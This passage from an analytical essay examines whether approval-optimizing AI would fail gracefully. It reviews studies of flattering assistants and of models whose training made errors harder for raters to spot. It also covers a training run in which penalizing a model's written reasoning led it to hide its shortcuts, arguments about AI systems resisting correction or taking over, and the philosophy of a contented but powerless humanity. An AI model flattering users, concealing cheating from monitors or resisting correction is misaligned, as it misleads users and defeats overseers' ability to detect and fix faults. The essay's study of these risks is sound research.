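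The flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. This may help explain why people don't object, since a missing point of view, unlike a false statement, gives the reader nothing to check. Each participant also saw only one kind of answer, so they couldn't compare the two.

These experiments establish that flattery itself raises ratings, which the Claude ratings can't, but not that it damages relationships. Participants reported their intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether they later apologized. In the second experiment, the AI was given only one side of a deliberately ambiguous conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), has three experiments with 2,405 participants and finds that a single flattering conversation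 reduces people's willingness to take responsibility.

OpenAI's users rejected an extreme amount of the same behavior that people in these experiments preferred in ordinary amounts. Optimizing for approval tends to push a system toward the amount people like best, which is less than the amount that makes them complain.

### Errors that training makes harder to see

Flattery exploits a taste people already have, but training on ratings can also make raters worse at judging answers. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the raters. In a talk that October, Dragan described how such an experiment works. Researchers choose a task for which they know the true score, train a model on people's ratings, and compare the ratings with the true scores. The ratings went up while performance got worse, apparently because the model's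 answers became harder to evaluate.

Also in 2024, Williams and colleagues found that systems trained on user feedback could learn to target users who were easily influenced. In a related example from Dragan, someone with an addiction may want to be free of it, but in the moment he rates an assistant that encourages him higher than one that tells him to stop.

A fault is much harder to notice when it affects only easily influenced people, because the people most likely to complain never see it. Suppose a city's AI service misleads only the 2% of residents who are easiest to influence. An inspector who reads 20 residents' conversations at random has a 67% chance of picking no one who was misled. If she surveys everyone, the average rating will look excellent, and the misled residents may be among the most satisfied.

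Later work suggests that these results depend on what developers reward. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, training on immediate ratings led an assistant to mislead customers, but training on ratings given after a simulated purchase made it more honest. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested didn't push Claude towards disempowering answers. In their December sample, potential for distortion was more common when users were in distress, which hints at the pattern Williams and colleagues described. The assistant may have treated these users differently, or they may have asked for more advice about their lives, and the transcripts alone aren't enough to tell which.

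More ratings won't necessarily help. Dragan suggested that a reward model should stay uncertain about what people want instead of settling on one best guess. That would protect against accidental patterns, such as concluding that people love emojis because a few good answers contained them, but she added that it wouldn't protect against feedback that is consistently wrong in one direction. If every rater misses the same flaw, more ratings only make the system more confident that the flaw is harmless.

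### Penalizing the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. When a model is about to cheat on a task, its plan to do so often appears there. Developers may be tempted to penalize the model for writing this. Google did so by accident in one training run, when a penalty meant for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, and Vincent Cheng (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, has quoted the main figures. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

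If those features rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved, even though the number of shortcuts had grown by about a quarter.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a shortcut gains a model *g* points and the penalty for getting caught is *L* points. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, the shortcut brings in on average

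g − qL

Let *g* be 1 and *L* be 10. If the grader catches 80% of the shortcuts that the model mentions, each one loses 7 points on average. If it catches only 5% of those the model doesn't mention, each one gains half a point. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so it can remove the mention and keep the shortcut. This can happen without the model intending to deceive.

Cotra's story about Alex depends on the possibility that penalties teach concealment instead of honesty. Google measured a case of this in a run where a penalty made the model less open about its shortcuts without reducing how often it took them. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was small, though, and was not part of any model that Google released. At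 the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

Disapproval still works when the grader can see the misconduct itself. If the council checks where patrol cars went and penalizes the service for skipping streets, the cars will visit more streets. Penalizing the service for logs that mention skipped streets may only lead it to leave them out of the logs. Very often, though, people rely on logs because they can't see the misconduct itself.

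*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find tasks that reward cheating, then repair those tasks. This avoids most of the pressure to produce reasoning that looks good, but not all of it. If a company repeatedly discards models whose reasoning looks bad and keeps the others, it is still selecting for reasoning that looks good.

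Developers may not know how far they can trust a model's written reasoning. Vincent Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contained. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test that measures it didn't exist yet.

### Faults found late and faults never found

Nearly all of this evidence concerns faults that somebody eventually found. Some users regretted their messages as soon as they sent them. OpenAI's users took a few days to notice, and Google's researchers found the silent shortcuts by reviewing a completed run. A failure discovered late can still be graceful, as long as the damage done by then is repairable.

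It is less reassuring when other people find out that someone was misled but that person never does. Examples are the Claude users who kept their false beliefs and the participants who left an experiment surer that they were right. A society can still correct such faults, because a researcher or regulator can report them even when the people affected are content. But those people may not welcome the correction. A developer that makes its model less flattering can expect lower ratings from the users it is trying to help.

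In each of these cases, the outsiders could check the system against something other than approval. Cheng and colleagues had the verdicts of a Reddit forum, Google had the solutions themselves, and in the experiments on misled raters the researchers knew the right answers. Where no such standard exists, nobody can discover the fault. A ten-year plan for a city's economy, for example, can't be checked against a known right answer, and by the time the results are in, the system may have shaped the statistics that describe them. AI tools that help people check AI work might supply some of the missing standards.

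Nobody can study a fault that nobody has noticed, so the lack of recorded cases supports neither side. The quick fix to GPT-4o is good evidence of how people handle the faults they find, but no evidence of what share of faults they find.

People can estimate how often they miss some kinds of fault by planting them. The council could secretly remove fifty real complaints from the monthly crime figures and see how many its auditors miss. Experiments with known answers work similarly, and give a fair idea of how often people overlook familiar kinds of error, such as a bug in a program or a false claim about a television. But the slow-failure view is mainly about errors that people wouldn't recognise even if someone pointed them out, and nobody can plant such an error without first understanding it.

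## Whether people could still act on what they notice

If the city's auditors discover that the security service has been hiding burglaries, and the council believes them, the council still has to change the service's goal or replace the service. OpenAI could quickly withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because it had an older model ready and ran its own servers. But the council may find that nobody on its staff can run the emergency line any more, that companies profiting from the service are lobbying to keep it, or that the service itself is working against the change.

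### Five ways to get stuck

Christiano's 2019 essay says little about why people who saw AI systems optimizing for the wrong measures couldn't stop them. A year later, Clarke proposed five mechanisms, assuming a world in which AI already runs a very large part of the economy.

*Collective action problems* arise when everyone would gain if all stopped, but each loses by stopping alone. Clarke's example is crime-prediction software that is biased against people of colour. A police chief who gives it up will probably report more crime the next year and damage their career. Shah questioned the example because people might, on reflection, prefer less crime and a biased program to more crime and biased officers. Clarke accepted this but added that using the program might entrench it and set a precedent for more powerful systems.

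*Regulatory capture* happens when people who profit from the systems use their money and influence to block new rules. Clarke cites the $17 million that Facebook spent lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators wanted to restrain it.

Ambiguity slows people down because life does get better for a while. Defenders of the systems can cite excellent figures, since the systems optimize those figures, while critics may have only a vague sense that something is missing.

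*Dependence* makes stopping too disruptive. Clarke imagines a study showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would try to modify the grid and discredit the study, but they would be very unlikely to switch off the power. With AI, people would also lose skills, because a society whose doctors and lawyers are mostly AI systems would close most of its medical and law schools.

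*Opposition* comes from the systems themselves, and its form depends on how general they are. A police system that minimizes each day's complaints would gain nothing from a long publicity campaign, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could distract its opponents with other issues, cut funding for research into better AI, or undermine the leaders of the reform movement.

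Collective action problems, capture and ambiguity only delay correction, since a country can still sign a treaty or replace its regulators later. Opposition from the AI systems can prevent correction permanently if they are strong enough to win. Clarke is inconsistent about dependence, saying in one passage that it can make the loss permanent and in another that it only makes correction late and costly. Which is right seems to depend on whether the system cooperates. The city loses only time and money if the security service keeps working while new emergency operators are trained. But if the service can stop work before they are ready, or threaten to, the city may never be able to stop depending on it.

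Clarke finds the mechanisms at work in three historical cases:

| | Climate change | The spread of farming | The colonization of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulatory capture | Yes | | |
| Ambiguity | Yes | | Yes |
| Dependence | | Yes | |
| Opposition | | | Yes |

Farming arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years, but farmers outnumbered and displaced the foragers around them. After some generations, the farmers also couldn't go back to foraging, because there were too many of them to feed that way and they had lost too many of the old skills.

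The closest parallel is New Zealand, where the Māori were the only people in 1769. The British offered guns and metal tools for land, and each tribe had good reason to trade, because the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns. But together the sales allowed more settlers to come and dominate a farming economy. According to Clarke, the British bought over 30% of the country in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money.

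For a long time the relationship between the Māori and the British seemed good. Trade made the Māori better off, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it under an 1863 law, and went to war. By 1872 the British had a great deal of control over the country's future.

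In this case, a collective action problem and ambiguity kept the Māori from limiting settlement while they still could, and British opposition then made the loss permanent. A chief who foresaw all this could have done little about it by refusing guns for his own tribe.

The parallel is limited because the Māori didn't train the British or choose their goals, whereas developers do both with AI, however imperfectly. Clarke also looked for cases that fit, and suggests that someone search for cases where the mechanisms operated and people recovered anyway.

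Another of Clarke's examples may be such a case. CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime, rewarded officers for good figures, so they misreported crimes. In one year New York's reported crime fell 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. The manipulation came out partly because there were officers to interview. Clarke worried that it would be harder to catch an AI system tampering with its own measurements. Shah replied that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a neural network than inside a brain. Another commenter pointed out that it is still easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why an algorithm chose a post.

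### When institutions stop needing people

Clarke's mechanisms explain why institutions meant to serve people might fail to correct a mistake. In *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why institutions serve people in the first place. One reason is that people control them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions can't function without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if it treats them badly enough.

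AI removes the second reason as it replaces human work and judgement. The first then weakens too, because a government that needs nothing from its voters risks less by ignoring them. Losses in one area also cause losses in others. Companies that need few workers can spend their wealth influencing laws and culture in ways that may leave people with even less say over companies. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

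An approval-optimizing system doesn't quite fit this account, because it still needs people to rate it after it no longer needs them to work. This gives people some leverage over it, but less than they have now, because a system can manufacture good opinions in a way that it can't manufacture a human nurse's day of work.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) puts a related argument into a formal model. In the model, an AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. Protective institutions can then keep people at least as well off as they were before AI only while

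D + C > N

where *D* is the AI's dependence on people, *C* is what a conflict would cost it, and *N* is the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 5%, losing their labour would cost the AI the equivalent of 3%, and a conflict would cost it 4%. The AI then does better by leaving people their share. Once robots have replaced the workers, *D* falls to zero, and the remaining 4% is no longer enough to protect them.

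One reply is that AI will make the economy so large that people need only a tiny part of it. The paper answers that *N* then has to shrink as fast as the AI finds new uses for resources, while technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far. If a small group of people controls the AI, the same reasoning applies to that group and everyone else, and the outcome depends on how much the group cares about other people.

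### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as an onlooker, with each loss of influence leading to the next and almost nobody fighting back. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI, and some opponents of AI have tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

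Jedlička also expects the decline to differ between countries, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss. He points out that the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and that China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over how companies use AI.

He expects rival political blocs, one living off AI and the other shut out by it, and thinks fear of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, but he doesn't infer that people would put things right. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. In 2019, Christiano also allowed for public anger but expected it to produce badly aimed reforms.

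Jedlička's criticism is strongest against the idea that people would gradually lose power without a struggle. It gives less reason to think they would win, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance has its best chance early, before AI has replaced most workers, but at that stage the harm is still easy to dispute.

Ngo also doubted that competition would force institutions to accept harmful systems. He asked what could make a police department give an AI enough power to deceive the public if the department itself didn't want that. He thought such institutions were under too little pressure to be forced into this, since voters hardly look at the laws politicians pass and public opinion barely affects the police or the civil service. The biggest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve and could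 afford to turn down a dangerous advantage. Finance, health care and education were already heavily regulated for much smaller risks. He argued that even a new cold war would depend on a few key technologies and would give governments a reason to supervise their economies more closely.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming competition would increase. He argued that if AI makes measurable goals easier to achieve, organizations that pursue such goals will succeed more often and gradually control more resources. Ngo answered that this happens only where success depends on somebody reading the measures. For example, a company that maximizes this year's revenue can still go bankrupt next year.

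Ngo's answer works for companies that quickly suffer the consequences of their mistakes. It does little for a service whose contract depends on a survey, and an approval-optimizing system is such a service. Ngo's argument also leaves out that a bureaucracy that is slow to adopt a bad system may be just as slow to remove it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies those institutions would have to restrain.

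### Using AI to repair AI

People who can't fix a faulty AI system themselves might get a better one to do it. Carl Shulman relied on this possibility in the comments on *What failure looks like*, where he argued that a partial loss of control is unstable and soon moves towards either repair or a near-total loss of control. The only lasting mixture he described was one in which some countries lost control and others kept it. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control.

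Christiano didn't answer that comment. In the comment just before it, he had written that even if people failed to solve alignment, they would probably have AI systems that helped defend them against others, at least for a time. Shah was more hopeful and thought that people would naturally use AI to improve their own reasoning, so they could keep up.

In response to Shulman's argument, a commenter called SoerenMind objected that somewhat trustworthy systems may also aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to make AI trustworthy. The plan works if people can check the solutions, but if they could, supervising AI wouldn't have been very hard in the first place. The post itself, *What failure looks like*, raises the similar problem that an automated watchdog can suppress influence-seeking systems only while it understands more than they do. If developers build the watchdog by machine learning,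 it may start to seek influence too.

In a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, Christiano described how AI-assisted supervision might work. One AI proposes plans. Developers randomly sample some of them, and people rate each sampled plan with the help of a supervising AI. If this help is good enough, people give a low score to every sampled plan that the planner knows they would reject on reflection. Training then favours a planner that tries to make good plans.

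In Alfour's scenario, a supervisor can judge plans up to a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan for years and gets approval for a plan that ends in disaster much later. Christiano asked why the planner would learn to look that far ahead when the supervisor did not. In his design, both are parts of one network and see the same data, so anything the planner learns about the future could also help the supervisor. His own research concerned cases where this fails because the planner uses knowledge that the supervisor's answers leave out.

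Alfour was more worried about what happens outside the network. When an AI takes notes, uses tools and works with other systems, the combination can think in ways that no single part can. Christiano agreed that, in principle, such a combination could work to disempower everyone even if nothing inside the AI represented that aim. People inspecting the network would then find nothing wrong.

Christiano thought developers could test many safety methods before anything depended on them. For example, if a method requires people to understand a model's internal workings, developers can check whether people understand models too weak to cause a catastrophe. He was almost certain developers could study reward hacking in advance. He thought it more likely than not that they could also study systems that behave well only to protect hidden goals, if such systems turn out to be a problem.

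Alfour expected that methods that work in the laboratory would fail in the real world. A deployed system might store information in so many places that inspectors couldn't tell where it was making its decisions. Shulman's argument therefore depends on how well laboratory results hold in the real world, because people would have to trust an AI supervisor to judge very dangerous plans after seeing it judge only safer ones.

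### Slowing down

If repairs need more time, developers could slow down. In August, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened its security after an incident known as the Hugging Face hack.

Pausing one step for two weeks delays the final result by less than two weeks unless everything else has to wait for that step. During the pause, a company's researchers can continue with smaller experiments, and its competitors can continue all their work.

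Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

Anthropic has described similar requirements for a real pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company suggested a global arrangement loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to carry on at full speed. According to Fortune, Anthropic has also written that some of its senior leaders and many employees signed a letter calling for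 greater coordination on pacing.

In his discussion with Alfour, Christiano predicted delays of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and of one or two years in a typical case that ended badly. OpenAI's two-week pause was much shorter, and it followed a security incident rather than the kind of evidence Christiano thought would persuade companies to wait that long. An example of such evidence would be an experiment in which an AI behaves well while its overseer can correct it and disables the overseer as soon as it can. Alfour doubted that a laboratory result would be enough, and he expected that a real system wouldn't try anything until it was strong enough to succeed.

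Christiano's essay adds that being good at stopping small failures early can make this worse. People may then never see a medium-sized failure, and without one they may not agree to anything expensive.

Pausing training is also an easy kind of correction, because nobody depends on a model that doesn't exist yet and the model can't resist. A pause tests whether a company will slow down while its competitors carry on, which is Clarke's collective action problem, but not whether a city could switch off a system that already runs its hospitals.

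### Keeping a way back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal right to stop an AI system, and physical access to it, but can't realistically stop it because they have no workable alternative. It recommends separate backup systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. The city could have people run the emergency line for one weekend a month. Calls would take longer on those weekends and residents would complain, so a system that seeks high ratings would have a reason to argue against the practice.

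Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, would rather give the system a different goal, which is to preserve people's power to get whatever they might want. They measure one person's power *I* in bits. Someone who can choose among *k* different goals and be sure of reaching the one she picks has

I = log₂ k

A resident who can choose among eight ways of policing her street has 3 bits of power over it. If only one way is left, she has none, even if she is delighted with it. A system with the goal of preserving this power would count the loss of an alternative as a harm even when ratings stayed high.

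To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours equality. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2. If one of them has all 6 bits and the other has none, it drops to about zero. The formula thus penalizes the outcome in which a few people control the AI and everyone else depends on their goodwill.

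Heitzig and Potham argue that such a system would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. So far they have worked this out for simplified situations and left practical tests to a later paper. The system would need a good model of how the world works and how people behave, and a flaw in that model could lead it to protect choices that people don't really have. Developers would also have to train a system to adopt this goal, and they can't yet do that reliably for any goal.

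### Months, years or decades

How much people can do depends on how much time they have between the first noticeable faults and when they can no longer recover.

If they have *months*, they can use only what they have already prepared, and without that preparation correction is unlikely. A company can restore an old model and a city can switch to a backup, if these exist. A pause of a few weeks would help if every developer took part, but a few months is too short to negotiate and verify a new treaty or train a new generation of doctors. People would have to rely heavily on AI to find and repair the faults, with little time to check its work. Christiano guesses that the slow phase might last about a year, which is close to this case.

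With *years*, governments can pass laws and agree on limits, cities can train staff, and researchers can test AI supervisors on planted faults before trusting them with real ones. Competition is probably the greatest obstacle, because a few years is long enough for a country that slows down alone to fall far behind. People can also waste the time, as in Christiano's 2021 story, where they have about three years once the world has become strange and spend much of their effort on better sensors. If Shulman is right, AI-assisted repair will either succeed or permanently fail during this period.

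Decades give people many more chances to correct mistakes, and Christiano thought that thirty years would make the danger much smaller. But slow harm is easier to ignore. Clarke suspects that countries would have cooperated more on climate change if its effects had appeared faster. He is very unsure how this balances out for AI, but leans towards thinking that faster progress is worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

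Dependence also has time to grow over decades. The Māori lost control of New Zealand over roughly a century, and they had most of their bargaining power at the beginning. A city that discovers the fault in its security service after two years can rehire its former emergency operators, but after forty years it may have nobody left who has ever answered an emergency call.

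## How bad a contented but powerless humanity would be

Suppose the city never gets its human emergency operators back. The AI security service answers every call, crime is low, and residents live long, enjoyable lives, but nobody can change how the service works or what it is for. Now suppose the whole world is like this, so that everyone leads a pleasant life but no one can change where society is going anymore. People who disagree about whether approval-optimizing AI fails gracefully could agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about how bad it is.

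This failure is catastrophic by the definition used so far. But we can't determine from a definition whether such a world would be nearly as bad as extinction or better than the present.

### Better or worse than today

A commenter on Grue_Slinky's critique of *What failure looks like* imagined a world where everyone alive leads a great life and still has love, honour and justice, but has little control over the future. From moment to moment, that world is better than today's. But people never get to use the resources of space, so on a view that counts all possible future lives, more than 99% of the future's potential value is lost.

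The commenter had recently described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them agreed with it. They thought Part I of Christiano's essay convincingly described a world where life is worse from moment to moment than it is today. Someone who replied to the commenter had been unsure, but thought the commenter's reading was at least what Christiano intended, because Christiano expected AI to make people richer in absolute terms.

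Clarke noticed the same confusion and listed four worlds that people might have in mind:

- People become far less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out, as some insects do now.
- People no longer suffer from disease or ageing, but they have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds.
- Life is better than today. People's values are one influence on the future among many, and people can use only 1% of the resources within reach in space.
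- Life is much better than today, because people kept correcting the proxies until these captured much of what they value. They still don't use all of those resources.

Clarke thinks Christiano meant something like the third of these worlds, but sees no clear reason to think it more likely than the others. One way to judge is to look at institutions that already pursue simple measures. CompStat, the police system that rewarded good crime figures, may have left cities less safe than they would have been without it. Pressure on academics to publish also does some harm, but much important research still gets done, and nobody has an obviously better system.

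An approval-optimizing AI has more reason than most systems to keep people content, because contented people usually give high ratings. But people who have learned to expect very little may also give high ratings, so a world with excellent survey results could still be Clarke's second world. The arguments below assume people really are content.

### When a loss of control is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines *permanent human disempowerment* as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. People can be healthy and prosperous and still be disempowered under this definition.

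However much the city relies on the service today, it hasn't permanently lost control if it could train new operators in three years. To have meaningful influence, people need institutions through which they can set the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. They don't need to supervise every action or understand every machine.

It is hard to prove that people have lost control permanently, because even if they haven't regained it after fifty years, they might still do so in the next fifty. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why people could never regain control, for instance because the AI systems would defeat any attempt. The number of deaths is also a poor guide to whether the loss is permanent. A disaster that kills billions may leave survivors who can rebuild and choose their own course, and a population may lose that ability forever without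 anyone dying.

The paper counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if it curtails humanity's future potential. It acknowledges that this test involves value judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

On a *total view*, the value of a future is the sum of the well-being in it, including that of people who will exist only if things go a certain way. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many such people there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Ten billion contented people on Earth would be one ten-trillionth of that number, so "more than 99%" greatly understates the loss. If computers could run human minds, the number would be higher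 still:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind = 10³⁸ minds

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A comfortable civilization that can never leave its planet fits the second half of this definition.

On the total view, this world is much closer in value to extinction than to the best possible future. Suppose the best future is worth 100, the contented world 1 and extinction 0. Someone who maximizes expected value would then be indifferent between the certainty of the contented world and a gamble with a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance that everyone dies. Anyone who finds that gamble monstrous has a reason to doubt the total view, or at least that people should act on it alone.

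How bad this outcome is also depends on how value grows with population. Bostrom argues that one needn't be a utilitarian to accept his conclusion, and that it holds even if only a significant part of what matters adds up across people. But suppose value rises by one point each time the population grows tenfold. Ten billion people would then have a value of 10, and a population filling the supercluster would have a value of 23. The contented world would lose a little over half of the possible value, which is a great loss but far less bad than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues more generally against focusing only on existential risk, an approach that makes sense if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless.

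How much is lost also depends on what people would have done if they had kept control. *No Easy Eutopia* discusses the view that, among futures in which humanity survives, only a narrow range achieve most of the value of the best feasible one. If that is right, people who kept control would probably miss most of that value too. Suppose they would reach 10 out of 100 on average. Ending up in the contented world, at 1, would then be a loss of 9 points instead of 99. Extinction would be a loss of 10, so losing control would still be nine-tenths as bad as extinction.

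Forethought's *Better Futures* uses similar numbers to compare two aims. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, removing all risk of extinction adds 2 points out of 100, while making the surviving future as good as possible adds 72. These figures are illustrative, but they show why someone who holds the total view may take little comfort from the claim that approval-optimizing AI would keep people alive.

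The total view doesn't value human control for its own sake, though. If the system filled other star systems with minds that gave it high ratings because they really were happy, a total utilitarian might consider this one of the best possible outcomes. If those minds only seemed happy, as in Tomasik's near misses, the outcome could be worse than extinction. The commenter's figure of 99% therefore assumes that the AI does nothing valuable with the resources people can't use. Bostrom's definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI systems or minds they create, so humanity could be permanently disempowered without an existential catastrophe in his sense.

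### Counting only the people who exist

Bostrom also considers *person-affecting* views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. Extinction then matters because it cuts lives short, and people who never exist lose nothing. When Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. He considered that a large disaster, but roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. In the contented world, nobody's life is cut short and people live more pleasantly, so on this view it looks like a gain.

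Counting later generations barely changes the result. Any event large enough to transfer control of the world to AI also changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. A woman born into the contented world in 2150 would not have existed if people had kept control, so she can't be worse off than she would otherwise have been.

Bostrom raises a possibility that could reverse this conclusion. If medical advances stop ageing, some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the resources of space. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. Someone who benefited could have billions of years of experience with a greatly expanded mind, and a 1% chance of that may be worth more than an ordinary lifetime. That depends on whether extra resources keep improving a life. Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people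 with far less money, but he can't yet buy a larger mind or another thousand years of life.

An approval-optimizing system would have good reason to cure ageing, since few people would disapprove. It would have less reason to offer people things they can't imagine and so don't miss. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore needs to know whether people are content now and also what the system would give them over the very long run.

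The two views also differ on how long a delay is worth accepting to reduce risk. Bostrom calculates that, on a total view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. On a person-affecting view, even a century's delay would be useless to nearly everyone now alive. A person who expects to die of old age before people learn to build AI safely might knowingly accept a contented but powerless life.

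### Contentment and contact with reality

Both views can treat control as merely a means to well-being. Other people value control for itself, or object to contentment that rests on deception. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. While connected to it, a user would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to actually do things, not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a human-made reality.

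Unlike people in the tank, people in the contented world have real friends and real homes, and they may be right about nearly everything around them except who makes the decisions. A resident might campaign for years for a new park and celebrate when the council approves it. She never learns that the AI had chosen the site long before and let the campaign run because residents enjoy winning.

Nozick discussed this kind of case too. He imagined a *result machine*, which brings about in the real world whatever result its user would have produced. The park really exists, but the resident had no part in creating it. What disturbed him most about such machines was "their living of our lives for us". In a later version of the argument, he described a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family, while the critics only pretend to admire his work and his children secretly detest him. Few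 parents would wish such a life for a child, even if the child never found out. Nozick also considered a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, and found it less objectionable but still bad.

If the AI openly told people that it would keep control, they would no longer be deceived. But they would still lack the power to choose their future, and Nozick thought people want to actually make choices rather than only seem to.

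Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces the argument against hedonism to two premises: plugging into the machine would not be best for a person, and hedonism implies that it would be. If both premises are true, hedonism is false. The same argument would show that a pleasant life under an AI's control isn't necessarily the best life.

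One reply is that people refuse the machine because they prefer whatever they are used to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants refused in a test by the philosopher Dan Weijers, but about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. When Weijers removed distracting details, asked people to choose for a stranger, and made neither life the one the stranger was used to, the answers moved 40 percentage points towards the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, relies on the reverse question of whether people would want to leave their present life if they learned it was a simulation. Many don't want to leave.

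Bramble answers that the argument doesn't depend on what people would choose. We can ask directly whether a life in the machine would be best for someone, and most people who consider this say no. Critics try to explain that intuition away. Roger Crisp, for instance, suggests that early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive and so had more descendants. Bramble asks which intuitions about well-being would survive such explanations, since any theory has to rely on some of them. This is a good challenge, because evolution also explains why people enjoy pleasure.

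The preference for the familiar weakens the evidence from people's reluctance to enter the experience machine, and the same applies to contented people's reluctance to leave a world that AI controls. If 95% of them turned down the chance to govern themselves again in a survey, that would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

Hedonists can also accept part of Nozick's point. Fred Feldman has proposed that pleasure counts for more when it is taken in something true. The resident's pleasure in her campaign would then count for less, while her pleasure in walking through the park would keep its full value. On this theory, the contented world is worse the more its people's happiness depends on false beliefs.

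### Accepting the facts and rejecting the verdict

Even if every factual claim of the graceful-failure view is true, people might never regain control. In this scenario, nobody dies, the system answers questions honestly, and it would return control if people asked. They never ask, because each year is pleasant and asking would mean giving something up. They are not permanently disempowered, since they have a realistic way to regain control. But if they never use it, space stays as empty as it would if they had no way to regain control, and on a total view the loss is just as large. The writer who compared a corrigible AI to a messiah thought that survival with such waste was about as bad as extinction, and admitted that this was probably an unusual position.

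Someone with a person-affecting view might call the same future a success. Someone who values autonomy might agree, as long as the system hadn't shaped people's wish to leave things as they are. Experiments on AI systems can show whether a system deceives people or changes what they want, but they can't settle this disagreement.

People who are unsure which view is right have a reason to keep the outcome reversible, because they can then change their minds. But if that means developing AI more slowly, some people will die of diseases that faster development would have cured, and on a person-affecting view those deaths count heavily against waiting.
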